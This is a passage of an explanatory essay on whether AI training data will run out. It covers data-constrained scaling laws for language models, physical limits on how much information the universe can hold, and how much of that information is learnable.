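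$$L(N)=\frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}}+3.43,$$

with $N$ in billions of parameters. The 3.43 is an asymptote, the loss that an infinitely large model would approach if the curve continued.

Kim and colleagues did better still with ensembles, training several models on the same data from different random parameters and averaging their predictions. With 300 million parameters per model, the loss had an asymptote of 3.34 as the number of models grew. The asymptote dropped to 3.27 when each model made more passes over the data with less weight decay, which would have made a single model overfit. It dropped to 3.17 when both the number of models and their size grew without limit.

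Kim and colleagues estimate that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much data as their ensembles to reach a loss of 3.17. This figure relies on extending several curves to infinity. The best ensemble they trained, with five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, reduced the data needed by a factor of 3.75. They expect the fivefold saving to persist with larger datasets, but the largest they tested had 1.6 billion tokens. Even if it does, training sets that grow 2.4-fold a year would use up the saving in less than two years.

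The reduction in data needed may be larger in a narrow field. Kim and colleagues further trained an existing 3-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% accuracy on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained on 73 billion tokens.

Stronger weight decay also explains much of an earlier result about diffusion language models, which learn by filling in randomly hidden words instead of predicting the next one. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that these models make better use of repeated data than ordinary language models do. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with 100 million tokens. With the usual weight decay, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the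 ordinary model 3.88. With strong weight decay, the losses were 3.48 and 3.42, so the diffusion model no longer had an advantage.

Xu and colleagues then used hidden words to train ordinary models, which learned to predict the next token both from the original text and from a copy with random gaps. At 1.4 billion parameters, this lowered the loss from 3.347 to 3.317, and they estimate that the method helps as much as having about 1.3 times as much data. The effect on capability is less clear, because the biggest improvement was from 45% to 55% correct on a test of yes-or-no questions, where guessing would get 50%.

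### When repetition does harm

Lovelace and colleagues built overfitting into the scaling law itself. In the simplest version, they count each repeated token as if it were fresh, but add a penalty:

$$L=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{\left(U(1+R)\right)^{\beta}}+P\,R\,\frac{N}{U}.$$

The penalty grows with the number of repeats $R$, and with the size of the model relative to the unique data. At first, another pass lowers the data term by more than it adds to the penalty, but eventually the penalty wins. A fuller version, with four fitted constants in the penalty instead of one, lets each repeat do more damage than the last. For a model with 250 million parameters and 200 million unique tokens, the data term and the penalty in that version add up to:

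- 1.41 nats after one pass
- 0.81 after four passes
- 0.71 after eight passes
- 0.91 after sixteen passes

Sixteen passes over the data are therefore worse than four. On the training runs that repeated data, the fuller version explains 99% of the variation in loss, and the effective-data formula explains 58%.

In a more demanding test, Lovelace and colleagues used several laws to choose models, then trained them. For 500 million unique tokens and $2\times10^{19}$ FLOP, they used the Chinchilla law to choose 700 million parameters and ten passes, which gave a loss of 3.02. Using the law with the penalty, they chose 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, which gave a loss of 2.88. They also found that raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1 cuts the penalty by about 70%, which fits Kim and colleagues' results.

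Muennighoff and colleagues had given the opposite advice, to train smaller models for more passes over the data. Lovelace and colleagues traced this advice to the constants for model size and data, which Muennighoff's team had fitted to points from the Chinchilla experiments. Those constants explained only 71% of the variation in the Lovelace team's single-pass runs, while constants fitted to those runs explained 99%. Using the new constants in Muennighoff's formula also led to a recommendation of larger models and fewer passes.

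The value of $R^*$ is just as sensitive. When Lovelace and colleagues fitted the effective-data formula to their own experiments, they got 7.8 with standard weight decay and 14 with strong weight decay. The runs from Muennighoff and colleagues gave 24 or 39, depending on the version of the formula. The ceiling on repeated data could thus be from 9 to 40 times the unique data, and the familiar figure of 16 is one estimate in that range.

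### How the ceiling changes with model size

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, argue that there is no single ceiling. They write effective data as $D+\eta D'$, where $D$ is fresh data, $D'$ is the extra data that a developer makes from it by repetition or paraphrasing, and $\eta$ is the value of an extra token compared with a fresh one. As $D'$ grows, $\eta$ shrinks, so the extra tokens are never worth more than $R^*$ times the fresh data. But here $R^*$ depends on the model:

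$$R^*=K\left(\frac{D}{N}\right)^{\rho}N^{\sigma}.$$

For repetition, both exponents are about $-0.4$, so the ceiling is lower for larger models and for models with more data per parameter. Under the fitted law, at 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 14 million parameters can get up to 20 times the value of its unique data. The limit is about 5 times for a model with 600 million parameters, the largest size that Qin and colleagues trained. Extrapolating to a model the size of Chinchilla gives a limit of 1.6 times.

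That last figure is probably too pessimistic. For the model with 8.7 billion parameters that made four passes through 44 billion tokens, the formula predicts a loss about 2% higher than with fresh data, but Muennighoff and colleagues measured 0.5%. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different text, but it suggests that the ceiling falls more slowly than the results from small models suggest.

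Qin and colleagues use their law to distinguish three situations for a model of a given size:

- Training is compute-bound if more passes or paraphrases would still lower the loss.
- It is data-bound if those have stopped helping and only fresh data would.
- It is model-bound if even fresh data has nothing left to add, and the developer needs a larger model.

New data from the physical world would be most valuable when training is data-bound, provided the data teaches the model something relevant. When training is compute-bound, developers can still use more compute instead. Qin and colleagues find that the compute-bound range narrows as models grow, so large models should need new data sooner.

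Xu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by another route. In the Chinchilla law, going from 100 million to 400 million unique tokens lowers the loss by the same amount for every model. In their experiments, larger models gained more. Their own law, SoftQ, therefore combines model size and data in one term:

$$L=E+\left(\frac{A}{N^{\rho}}+\frac{B}{U^{\rho/(1+\alpha)}}\right)^{\alpha/\rho}.$$

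Here $\rho$ (unrelated to the exponent in the law from Qin and colleagues) controls how sharply the scarcer resource dominates the loss. If the model is small, the first fraction is much larger than the second, and extra data barely reduces the loss. Xu and colleagues fitted several laws to runs with up to 300 million tokens, then used them to predict the losses at 400 million. SoftQ was off by about 0.006 nats, and the Chinchilla law by 0.031. *Skaling* (2026), which proposes another law linking model size and data, also reports smaller errors than the Chinchilla law in most of its tests.

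### The price of data

Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, start from the observation that the Chinchilla law breaks down when data is very scarce. For a training set of 1,000 tokens, the refitted data term alone comes to 167 nats. But a model that has learned nothing, and gives every token in a vocabulary of 32,000 the same probability, has a loss of only $\ln 32{,}000$, or 10.4 nats. Bryant and Liu call this the uninformed baseline, $L_0$, and keep the loss between it and $E$:

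$$L=\frac{E+h\,L_0}{1+h},\qquad h=\frac{b}{T^{\beta}}+\frac{a}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{c\,N^{\gamma}}{D^{\delta}}.$$

$T$ is the total number of examples the model sees, including repeats, and $D$ is the number of unique examples. The three parts of $h$ stand for too little training, too small a model and overfitting. If $h$ is small, the formula behaves much like the Chinchilla law, and if $h$ is very large, the loss approaches $L_0$.

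Separating $T$ from $D$ makes it possible to give each a price. A developer with a fixed budget can buy more unique data or pay for more training on the data already in hand, and should stop when another dollar brings the same improvement either way. Bryant and Liu worked through an example in which they measured the price of a token by the number of FLOP that the same money would buy:

| Price of one token | Unique tokens to buy | Passes | Parameters | Loss | Share of budget spent on data |
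|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 320 billion | 1 | 5.2 billion | 2.14 | 0% |
| $10^{10}$ FLOP (web text) | 120 billion | 2.7 | 4.4 billion | 2.14 | 12% |
| $10^{12}$ FLOP (licensed text) | 6.3 billion | 80 | 1.2 billion | 2.30 | 63% |
| $10^{13}$ FLOP (experts or simulations) | 0.86 billion | 1,250 | 0.21 billion | 2.66 | 86% |

Bryant and Liu chose the overfitting constants for illustration, so the exact figures mean little. But the example shows why an unlimited supply isn't enough. The developer can buy as much data as the budget allows in every row, but the model still gets much worse as the price rises. Robot trials and laboratory measurements would presumably belong near the bottom of the table.

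The 1,250 passes in the last row seem to contradict Lovelace and colleagues, who found sixteen passes harmful in some cases. This is partly because Lovelace and colleagues record the loss at the end of training, while Bryant and Liu take the lowest loss at any point during training, since a developer can stop there. Under Bryant and Liu's measure, extra passes can waste compute but never do harm.

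They also disagree with Kim and colleagues about model size. In Bryant and Liu's formula, every dataset has a best model size, beyond which a larger model does worse even with unlimited training. Kim and colleagues found no such limit in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters trained on 200 million tokens, as long as they adjusted weight decay for each model. Bryant and Liu fit their formula to one training recipe at a time, so both results can be right.

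### How far apart the predictions are

The newer laws fit small experiments well but give very different estimates of the remaining value of text. The table shows how much the loss of an infinitely large model would fall as its data grew from 15 to 300 trillion unique tokens, according to each team's fitted constants.

| Fit | Largest set of unique tokens behind it | $E$ | Predicted gain in nats |
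|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 500 billion | 1.69 | 0.048 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 500 billion | 1.82 | 0.021 |
| Qin and colleagues | 30 billion | 1.35 | 0.022 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 6 billion | 1.84 | 0.008 |
| Kim and colleagues, across recipes | 1.6 billion | 1.89 to 1.96 | 0.04 to 0.07 |
| Xu and colleagues | 400 million | 0.31 | 0.21 |

The teams used different text and, in some cases, different tokens, so the rows aren't strictly comparable, but these differences are unlikely to explain a 25-fold range. SoftQ is the outlier, and it predicted the losses at 400 million tokens most accurately. Its curve falls slowly towards a very low irreducible loss, so it predicts that more text would reduce the loss much further. Applying it to 300 trillion tokens means extrapolating to 750,000 times as much data as it was tested on.

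The irreducible loss is especially uncertain. Lovelace and colleagues estimated it at 1.84 nats with standard weight decay and 2.05 with strong weight decay, on the same text. The entropy of text can't depend on how a model is trained, so at least one of these estimates of it must be wrong.

Testing the laws at larger scales takes a lot of computing power. Bryant and Liu's new training runs used about $6\times10^{18}$ FLOP in total, roughly 80 million times less than Grok 4, although they also checked their formula against larger published experiments. Qin and colleagues used more than 250,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, and their largest model had only 600 million parameters. Their law, when fitted to models with 14 and 30 million parameters, predicted the results for larger ones with a typical error of about 8%. At a loss of 1.8 nats, that would be 0.14 nats, several times the gain that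 most of these fits predict from training on all the remaining text.

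## How much information physics allows

A ball of water two centimetres across contains more information than all public text, if one counts the state of every molecule. Physicists measure this information with thermodynamic entropy, which depends on how many microscopic arrangements would look the same from outside. Dividing the entropy by $k\ln 2$, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, gives the number of bits needed to specify which arrangement the water is in, about $1.7\times10^{24}$ at room temperature. By the page count from Villalobos and colleagues, the text of the indexed web takes up about $1.4\times10^{16}$ bits, about a hundred-millionth as many.

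Far more physical information exists than AI systems have used. It is harder to tell whether the supply has a limit, but physicists found most of the answer by studying black holes.

### The most a region of space can hold

Bousso's *The holographic principle* starts from a puzzle about the second law of thermodynamics, under which total entropy never decreases. Dropping a box of hot gas into a black hole seems to break this law, because the gas and its entropy disappear from view. In the 1970s Jacob Bekenstein proposed that a black hole has its own entropy, proportional to the area of its horizon, the surface from which nothing returns. The gas adds mass to the black hole, so the horizon grows and the total entropy doesn't fall.

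This works only if the gas doesn't have too much entropy for its energy and size. A careful experimenter could lower the box slowly to just above the horizon, extracting energy on the way, so that the box adds as little mass as possible when it drops in. For the second law to hold even then, the entropy of the box must satisfy

$$S\le\frac{2\pi kER}{\hbar c},$$

where $E$ is its total energy (including $mc^2$), $R$ is the radius of the smallest sphere that fits around it, $\hbar$ is the reduced Planck constant and $c$ is the speed of light. This is the Bekenstein bound. The ball of water weighs about 4 grams and has a radius of 1 centimetre, so it could hold at most $10^{39}$ bits.

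Physicists still disagree about the derivation. William Unruh and Robert Wald argued that radiation near the horizon would push the box upwards, and that the second law would then hold without the bound. But the bound has support that doesn't depend on the derivation. *Covariant entropy bound beyond general relativity* (2020) reports that Horacio Casini proved a version of the bound, and that it holds in many, perhaps all, systems with weak gravity.

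Adding mass to the ball raises the limit until the ball collapses into a black hole. At that point the entropy is

$$S=\frac{kc^3A}{4G\hbar},$$

where $A$ is the area of the horizon and $G$ is the gravitational constant. No stable object that fits inside the same sphere can have more. This is the holographic bound, and it allows $1.4\times10^{69}$ bits per square metre of surface. For a sphere with a radius of 1 centimetre, the limit is about $1.8\times10^{66}$ bits, and the black hole that reaches it has slightly more mass than the Earth.

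Bousso explains why the sphere's capacity depends on its surface area rather than its volume by dividing the sphere into cells one Planck length across. That length, about $1.6\times10^{-35}$ metres, may be the smallest distance that has any physical meaning. There are about $10^{99}$ cells, so storing one bit in each would far exceed the holographic bound. But filling every cell with as much energy as it can hold would take $10^{99}$ Planck masses, whereas a black hole of that size has only about $10^{33}$. The sphere would collapse into a black hole long before anyone could use all the cells.

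In this simple form, the bound fails for some regions that expand or collapse quickly, including large parts of the universe. Bousso's more general version, the covariant entropy bound, follows light rays from a surface for as long as they don't spread apart. The entropy they cross can't exceed the same quarter of the surface area. According to *How are Entanglement Entropies Related to Entropy Bounds?* (2024), physicists currently think the general bound holds everywhere in our universe, at least where they can describe space and time without a quantum theory of gravity. *Entropy applications in cosmology* (2026) still gives the limit as roughly one bit per Planck area. But nobody has derived the general bound from known laws, and Bousso accepts that it could be wrong.

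### Counting the observable universe

Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, calculated how much information the observable universe could hold and how much computation it could have performed since the Big Bang. A system with energy $E$ can carry out at most $2E/\pi\hbar$ elementary operations per second. If the universe has age $t$, the region from which light has had time to reach us has a volume of roughly $(ct)^3$. With matter of density $\rho$, it contains an energy of about $\rho c^2(ct)^3$. Multiplying the rate by the age, and ignoring factors such as $\pi$, gives

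$$\text{operations}\approx\frac{\rho c^5t^4}{\hbar}\approx10^{120}.$$

For the number of bits, Lloyd imagined converting all the matter into radiation, which would give it the most entropy it could have if one ignores gravity. The standard formula for hot radiation then leads to

$$\text{bits}\approx\left(\frac{\rho c^5t^4}{\hbar}\right)^{3/4}\approx10^{90}.$$

Storing that much information would take every particle in the observable universe. A complete record of the universe would therefore need a memory as large as the universe, so people can only ever record a small part of it.

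Including gravity raises the limit, because a black hole can have much more entropy than radiation with the same energy. Lloyd applied the holographic bound to the observable universe and got $(t/t_P)^2$, or about $10^{120}$ bits, where $t$ is the age of the universe and $t_P$ is the Planck time, $5.4\times10^{-44}$ seconds. He cautions that a reliable count would need a quantum theory of gravity, which doesn't exist yet.

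Existing black holes raise the entropy of the observable universe far above $10^{90}$ bits. *A Larger Estimate of the Entropy of the Universe* (Egan and Lineweaver, 2009) puts it at $3.1\times10^{104}\,k$, or about $4.5\times10^{104}$ bits, mostly from supermassive black holes. According to *A New Census of the Universe's Entropy* (2024), the total might be much higher, close to the cosmic maximum, if very heavy black holes also formed without stars, although nobody has shown that they did.

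None of this black hole entropy is available as data. An outside observer can measure only the mass, spin and electric charge of a black hole that has settled down. The $10^{104}$ bits are the amount of information hidden from that observer.

The often-quoted figure of $10^{122}$ bits comes from the cosmic event horizon, the boundary beyond which light emitted today will never reach us. Egan and Lineweaver calculated its entropy at $2.6\times10^{122}\,k$, or $3.8\times10^{122}$ bits. Lloyd's figure of $10^{120}$ is smaller mainly because he rounded heavily. The square of the universe's age in Planck times, $(t/t_P)^2$, is $6.5\times10^{121}$ for an age of 13.8 billion years, and restoring the factors he ignored gives about $3\times10^{122}$.

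Vopson (2021), in *Estimation of the information contained in the visible matter of the universe*, estimated only $6\times10^{80}$ bits because he counted just the type of each particle. By his estimate, 48% of the particles in ordinary matter are up quarks, 29% are down quarks and 23% are electrons. Shannon's entropy formula gives 1.509 bits per particle for this mixture, which he multiplied by about $4\times10^{80}$ particles. The count leaves out each particle's position and motion, as well as all light and neutrinos.

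Some of Vopson's assumptions are doubtful. He excludes light because he thinks particles without mass can carry information but not store it, but Lloyd notes that quantum computers already store bits in the polarisation of photons. Vopson also treats quarks as independent, although anyone who knows that a particle is a proton already knows which three quarks are in it. When he counts protons, neutrons and electrons instead, he gets about $2.5\times10^{80}$ bits. Either result is a reasonable estimate of how many bits it would take to list the particle types, but not of all the information in matter.

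### Why an infinite universe wouldn't help

Space may be infinite, and if so, the total amount of information could be too. But light from most of that space would never reach us. In *Emergent Biological Principles and the Computational Properties of the Universe*, Davies therefore uses "universe" to mean the region from which a given place, such as Earth, could in principle receive information. He leaves open whether space as a whole is infinite.

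*A Computational Anthropic Principle* (2010) points out that Lloyd's $(t/t_P)^2$ assumes a universe containing only matter. In such a universe, light from ever more distant regions would keep arriving, and $(t/t_P)^2$ would grow without limit. But the expansion of our universe is speeding up, and astronomers call the cause dark energy. If the density of dark energy stays constant, galaxies past a certain distance recede so fast that the light they emit after passing it never reaches us.

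The density of dark energy then sets a permanent maximum. Using the holographic bound, Davies gives it as

$$\frac{S}{k}=\frac{3c^5}{8G^2\hbar\rho_\Lambda},$$

where $\rho_\Lambda$ is the density of dark energy. At the measured value of about $7\times10^{-27}$ kilograms per cubic metre, this comes to $2.8\times10^{122}$, or $4\times10^{122}$ bits. A calculation in *Dark Energy, Anthropic Selection Effects, Entropy and Life* (2010) shows why the choice of bound matters. For a region that expands with the universe, the Bekenstein and simple holographic bounds grow without limit, but the covariant bound levels off at around $10^{123}\,k$.

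Recent observations have raised doubts about whether dark energy is constant. DESI, an instrument on a telescope in Arizona, has measured the distances of millions of galaxies. According to Centrum.cz's *47 milionů galaxií na jedné mapě*, DESI's three-year data differ from what constant dark energy would predict by 2.3 standard deviations. The difference rises to 3.1 when astronomers add data on the oldest light in the universe, and ranges from 2.8 to 4.2 when they also add data on exploding stars. Physicists usually require 5 before they claim a discovery.

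Lea (2026), in *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving*, reports further evidence that dark energy changes over time, but Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026) describes another 2026 result that moved part of the evidence back towards constant dark energy. DESI's full five-year analysis is due in 2027.

If dark energy faded to nothing, the maximum in Davies's formula would disappear, but people still might not be able to collect unlimited information. Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, argue that any civilisation could recover only a finite amount of energy and information, however the universe expands, unless some exotic effect of strong gravity allowed it to recover more. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, mentions a remote possibility that the universe will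 eventually collapse. Lloyd's calculation gives a finite amount of computation in that case too, at least until conditions become too extreme for known physics.

### The energy cost of a bit

People who record physical data need memory, and using the same memory again has a minimum cost in energy. A memory cell that may contain either 0 or 1 has an entropy of $k\ln 2$. Resetting it to 0, whatever it contained, removes that entropy. Under the second law, the surroundings must gain at least as much, which means that the cell gives off heat of at least

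$$E_{\min}=kT\ln 2,$$

where $T$ is the temperature of the surroundings. This is Landauer's limit, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, who proposed it in 1961. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, it is $2.9\times10^{-21}$ joules per bit.

The world uses roughly $6\times10^{20}$ joules of energy a year. If people spent all of it on erasing bits at room temperature, they could erase at most

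$$\frac{6\times10^{20}\ \text{J}}{2.9\times10^{-21}\ \text{J per bit}}\approx2\times10^{41}\ \text{bits}.$$

That is enough to erase all the text on the indexed web about $10^{25}$ times. Landauer's limit applies to erasing, so writing to blank memory could in principle take less energy. But once blank memory runs out, recording more means erasing something or building more memory. By Lloyd's deliberately high estimate, all the computers of 2001 together could store $10^{21}$ bits, less than a thousandth of what it would take to describe the ball of water.

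In *Universal Limits on Computation*, Krauss and Starkman extended the energy calculation to the whole future of the universe. They imagined machines that spread out at nearly the speed of light, convert matter into radiation and send it back. Because space is expanding, the machines could not return energy from beyond half the horizon distance, and the radiation that did return would lose energy on the way. If dark energy is constant, the machines could deliver about $3.5\times10^{67}$ joules.

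Processing a bit takes less energy at lower temperatures, but faint radiation from the cosmic horizon sets a minimum temperature. Dividing the available energy by $kT\ln 2$ at that temperature gives a maximum of $1.35\times10^{120}$ bits, a few hundred times less than the horizon's entropy. Krauss and Starkman calculate that computing power would reach this limit within 600 years if it kept doubling at its historical rate.

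### What a measurement can reveal

Quantum systems seem to offer a way around limits on storage. A qubit, the quantum version of a bit, can be in a combination of 0 and 1 described by two complex numbers called amplitudes. Writing them down exactly could take infinitely many digits. A system of $n$ qubits has $2^n$ amplitudes, so 300 qubits have about $2\times10^{90}$, as many as the bits in Lloyd's count for all matter.

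But nobody can read the amplitudes off. Measuring a qubit gives either 0 or 1, and the original combination is gone. Alexander Holevo proved in 1973 that no cleverer measurement avoids this problem. Suppose a sender prepares the qubits in state $\rho_i$ with probability $p_i$, and a receiver tries to work out which state it was. The information $I$ that the receiver gains satisfies

$$I\le S(\rho)-\sum_i p_iS(\rho_i)\le n,$$

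where $\rho$ is the average of the possible states and $S$ is now the quantum version of entropy, in bits. Three hundred qubits therefore yield at most 300 bits. An experimenter who can prepare the same state many times can estimate the amplitudes, but each copy again yields no more than 300 bits. The enormous number of amplitudes doesn't make a quantum system an enormous source of data.

### A dataset with a fixed size

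Physical data can also run out when there is only one object to measure. One example is the cosmic microwave background, light that has been travelling since about 380,000 years after the Big Bang. It comes from every direction, and its temperature varies very slightly across the sky. Cosmologists use these variations to estimate the six numbers in their standard model of the universe, such as the density of ordinary matter.

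They do this by splitting the map of the sky into patterns, or modes, from coarse to fine. A whole number $\ell$ labels the scale, and each scale has $2\ell+1$ independent modes. The model doesn't predict the strength of any single mode, only the average power $C_\ell$ at each scale. Scott, Contreras and colleagues (2016), in *The information content of cosmic microwave background anisotropies*, give the smallest possible uncertainty in that average as

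$$\frac{\Delta C_\ell}{C_\ell}=\sqrt{\frac{2}{2\ell+1}}.$$

At $\ell=2$ there are only five modes, so the uncertainty is 63%. At $\ell=1000$ there are 2,001, and the uncertainty falls to about 3%. A better telescope can't reduce this uncertainty, which cosmologists call cosmic variance, because we have only one sky to observe.

The European satellite Planck came fairly close to the limit. *Planck 2015 results. I. Overview of products and scientific results* (2015) counts 1,114,000 modes in the temperature data and 156,000 from polarisation. Scott and colleagues note that a very few bits per mode are enough to estimate the average power, so the part of the map relevant to the model would fit into about a megabyte. Measuring the temperature of each spot to more decimal places would describe our particular sky more precisely, but it would hardly improve the estimates of the six numbers.

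Mapping matter in three dimensions would provide much more. Ma and Scott (2015), in *How much cosmological information can be measured?*, estimate that the observable universe contains $10^{13}$ to $10^{15}$ usable modes, each worth about one bit. That is less than a tenth of the bits in the text of the indexed web. The estimate covers only variations that still preserve a record of the early universe, which gravity has erased in smaller structures. Stars, oceans and living things contain far more information, but not about the early universe.

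Ma and Scott give another example of how extra measurements can stop helping. Astronomers can use exploding stars to measure how fast the universe expands, but the rate near us differs slightly from the average because matter is unevenly distributed. Even infinitely many measurements of nearby exploding stars would therefore constrain the model only about as well as 10,000 modes.

### How the limits compare with public text

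The last column of the table shows how long a training set the size of the indexed web would take to reach each figure if it grew 2.4-fold a year, the past rate for language models.

| Quantity | Bits | Multiple of the web's text | Years of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of the ball of water | $1.7\times10^{24}$ | $10^{8}$ | 21 |
| Erasures that a year of world energy could pay for | $2\times10^{41}$ | $10^{25}$ | 66 |
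| Types of particles (Vopson) | $6\times10^{80}$ | $4\times10^{64}$ | 170 |
| Matter and radiation, without gravity (Lloyd) | $10^{90}$ | $7\times10^{73}$ | 194 |
| Cosmic event horizon (Egan and Lineweaver) | $3.8\times10^{122}$ | $3\times10^{106}$ | 280 |

If dark energy is constant, the information available to us is finite, but so large that no AI developer will come near the limit in the foreseeable future. Exponential growth in data use would reach even the largest estimate of that limit in under three centuries, but a lack of compute would stop the growth long before then.

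These figures count possible microscopic states, whether or not they contain any pattern, and no instrument can measure most of them. Even a perfect record of the ball of water would be out of date within about a trillionth of a second, because the molecules would have moved.

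## How much of the world's information can be learned

Lloyd's count of $10^{90}$ bits for all matter and radiation assumes a description that lists every microscopic detail. If a few laws determine those details, a full description could be far shorter. Tegmark (1996) argued in *Does the universe in fact contain almost no information?* that a complete description of the universe might need hardly any information, even though the universe looks endlessly complex to everyone inside it.

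### Short descriptions of complicated things

Tegmark measures information by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string of bits $x$ and then stops:

$$K(x)=\min\{|p| : U(p)=x\}.$$

$U$ is a fixed general-purpose computer, and $|p|$ is the length of program $p$ in bits. Switching to another programming language changes $K$ by at most a constant that is the same for every string.

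A one-line program can print a billion zeros, but printing the results of a billion coin flips takes a program of about a billion bits, because it can do little better than list them. Most strings are like the coin flips: fewer than one in a million can be shortened by 20 bits or more. But some things that look complicated have very short programs. The Mandelbrot set, for example, is a fractal with detail at every scale, yet it is just the set of points $c$ for which repeating $z\to z^2+c$ from $z=0$ stays bounded.

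Tegmark thinks the universe is like the Mandelbrot set. Soon after the Big Bang, the universe was in a simple state, with matter spread almost evenly. Quantum uncertainty rules out perfect evenness, so this state was a superposition of many slightly different arrangements. Gravity amplified the differences until the superposition included both Earth forming in one place and Earth forming a metre further north. A program that specifies the starting state and the laws generates all these arrangements together. An observer sees only one of them because large objects constantly interact with their surroundings, which hides the others.

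Picking one item from a simple collection can take a lot of information. A short program can print every possible string of a billion bits, but specifying one of them takes about a billion bits. In Tegmark's view, the positions of the stars are this kind of information. *Is the Universe Really So Simple?*, a reply to Tegmark, calls what an observer perceives in a single branch the "apparent information". Cameras and telescopes record only one branch, so apparent information is what matters for a dataset.

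Tegmark's argument depends on quantum mechanics applying to everything. If a measurement really selects one outcome at random, as some interpretations hold, he accepts that every such measurement adds to the universe's information. The dataset looks the same either way, with unpredictable outcomes and laws that may be very short. His argument therefore suggests that the part of new recordings worth learning could be tiny, not that new recordings will stop coming.

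### The ideal learner

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that would take full advantage of a world with short laws. It gives every program that could have produced the data so far a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the program's length. It drops programs that new data contradicts and predicts the next symbol by a weighted vote of the rest.

Suppose a program of $K$ bits generates everything the predictor will ever see. That program starts with a weight of $2^{-K}$ and never drops out, so the predictor gives the whole sequence at least that probability. Let $M(x_t\mid x_{<t})$ be the probability it gives to the symbol that actually comes next. Because $1-p$ is never more than $-\ln p$,

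$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\bigl(1-M(x_t\mid x_{<t})\bigr)\le-\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\ln M(x_t\mid x_{<t})\le K\ln 2.$$

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a bound on a predictor's total error over all time. For a world with a 1,000-bit program, the bound is 693. However long the predictor watched, there could be at most 1,386 times when it gave the right answer a probability of only one half.

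Solomonoff proved a similar result in 1978 for worlds that involve chance. The predictor's probabilities approach the true ones, and the total squared difference between them is at most a constant multiple of the complexity of the true distribution. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* describes this result as the main justification for the method.

A simple world would be a poor source of data for this ideal learner. A thousand bits is about the length of a text message. Once the learner had found the program, it would learn nothing from further observations except the outcomes of chance events.

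No real learner gets this benefit, because no computer can run the method. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) notes that Kolmogorov complexity and Solomonoff's predictor are incomputable. Some of the programs never finish, and there is no general way to tell them from slow ones. In *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences*, Hutter extended the method to narrower classes of possible worlds, for which computable versions exist, but the guarantee then holds only if the real world belongs to the chosen class.

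An approximation can lose the guarantee as well. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) considers predictors whose average difference from the ideal one, by a standard measure, is at most $\eta$. For infinitely many worlds, some predictor this close to the ideal has a total squared error of at least the order of

$$K+\eta\,2^{K}.$$

With $K=100$ and $\eta$ at one in a billion, the second term is about $10^{21}$. The proof uses a predictor that makes mistakes only after sequences to which the ideal predictor assigns very low probability. These mistakes hardly affect its average performance, but in one world those sequences are certain to occur. This is a worst case, so it doesn't mean that trained models do this badly on real data.

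The more practical problem is computing time. Kolmogorov complexity measures the length of a program, not its running time. The laws of physics might fit into a short program, but using it to predict whether a falling cup will break would mean simulating something like $10^{25}$ atoms. A learner with limited computing power needs shortcuts, such as the rule that ceramic cups tend to break on hard floors. Solomonoff's bound doesn't include these shortcuts, because a predictor with unlimited computing power doesn't need them.

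### What chaos leaves to learn

Some physical systems are hard to predict even for someone who knows their laws exactly. In a chaotic system, a small error in the starting state grows roughly as $e^{\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is the Lyapunov exponent. In each period of length $1/\lambda$, the forecaster loses about 1.44 bits ($\log_2 e$) of the information from the starting measurement.

Better instruments therefore help surprisingly little. Measuring the starting state twice as precisely adds one bit, which extends the forecast by only $0.69/\lambda$. The number of digits needed grows in proportion to the length of the forecast. (Tegmark writes that it grows exponentially, but that is true of the precision, not of the number of digits.)

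In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on the Lorenz equations, a standard example of chaos. The model had to predict the first 10 bits of the system's state 30 periods after the start. By then, about 43 bits of information about the starting state have been lost. The model's prediction loss was nearly the same with or without the starting state, but it still learned roughly which states the system visits and how often.

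Nobody can predict whether it will rain in a given town on a given day next July, but past records can be used to estimate how often it rains there in July. More years of records make the estimate more accurate, though each additional year improves it less than the one before.

### How much of the past helps with the future

Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby (2001), in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, worked out how quickly this kind of knowledge can build up. Let $S(T)$ be the entropy of a stretch of data of length $T$. The information that a past of length $T$ provides about a future of length $T'$ is

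$$I=S(T)+S(T')-S(T+T').$$

$I$ is the number of bits saved by describing the past and the future together instead of separately. A pattern that connects them makes the joint description shorter. If they are unrelated, there is no saving and $I$ is zero.

For long stretches, the entropy splits into two parts, $S(T)=S_0T+S_1(T)$. The first part grows steadily and cancels out of the formula. When the future is endless, only $S_1(T)$ remains, which Bialek and colleagues call the predictive information. It always grows more slowly than $T$, so the share of the data that helps with prediction shrinks towards zero, which they describe as "a law of diminishing returns".

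They distinguish three cases:

- **The predictive information stays finite.** Someone who has watched a perfectly regular pendulum long enough to know where it is in its swing has nothing more to learn. The same is true of a random process with known rules, if the next step depends only on the current one.
- **It grows with the logarithm of the data.** This happens when the rules are known except for a fixed number of parameters. With $m$ unknown parameters and $N$ observations, the predictive information grows as $\frac{m}{2}\log_2N$ bits.
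- **It grows as a power of the data,** $N^a$ with $a$ below 1. Here no finite list of parameters is enough, and more data keeps revealing finer detail. One example is learning the shape of an unknown smooth curve.

A coin with an unknown bias has one parameter, so a million flips yield about 10 bits. The standard model of cosmology has six parameters. With the roughly 1.27 million modes that the Planck satellite measured, the formula gives about 61 bits, plus a constant that depends on what cosmologists already knew.

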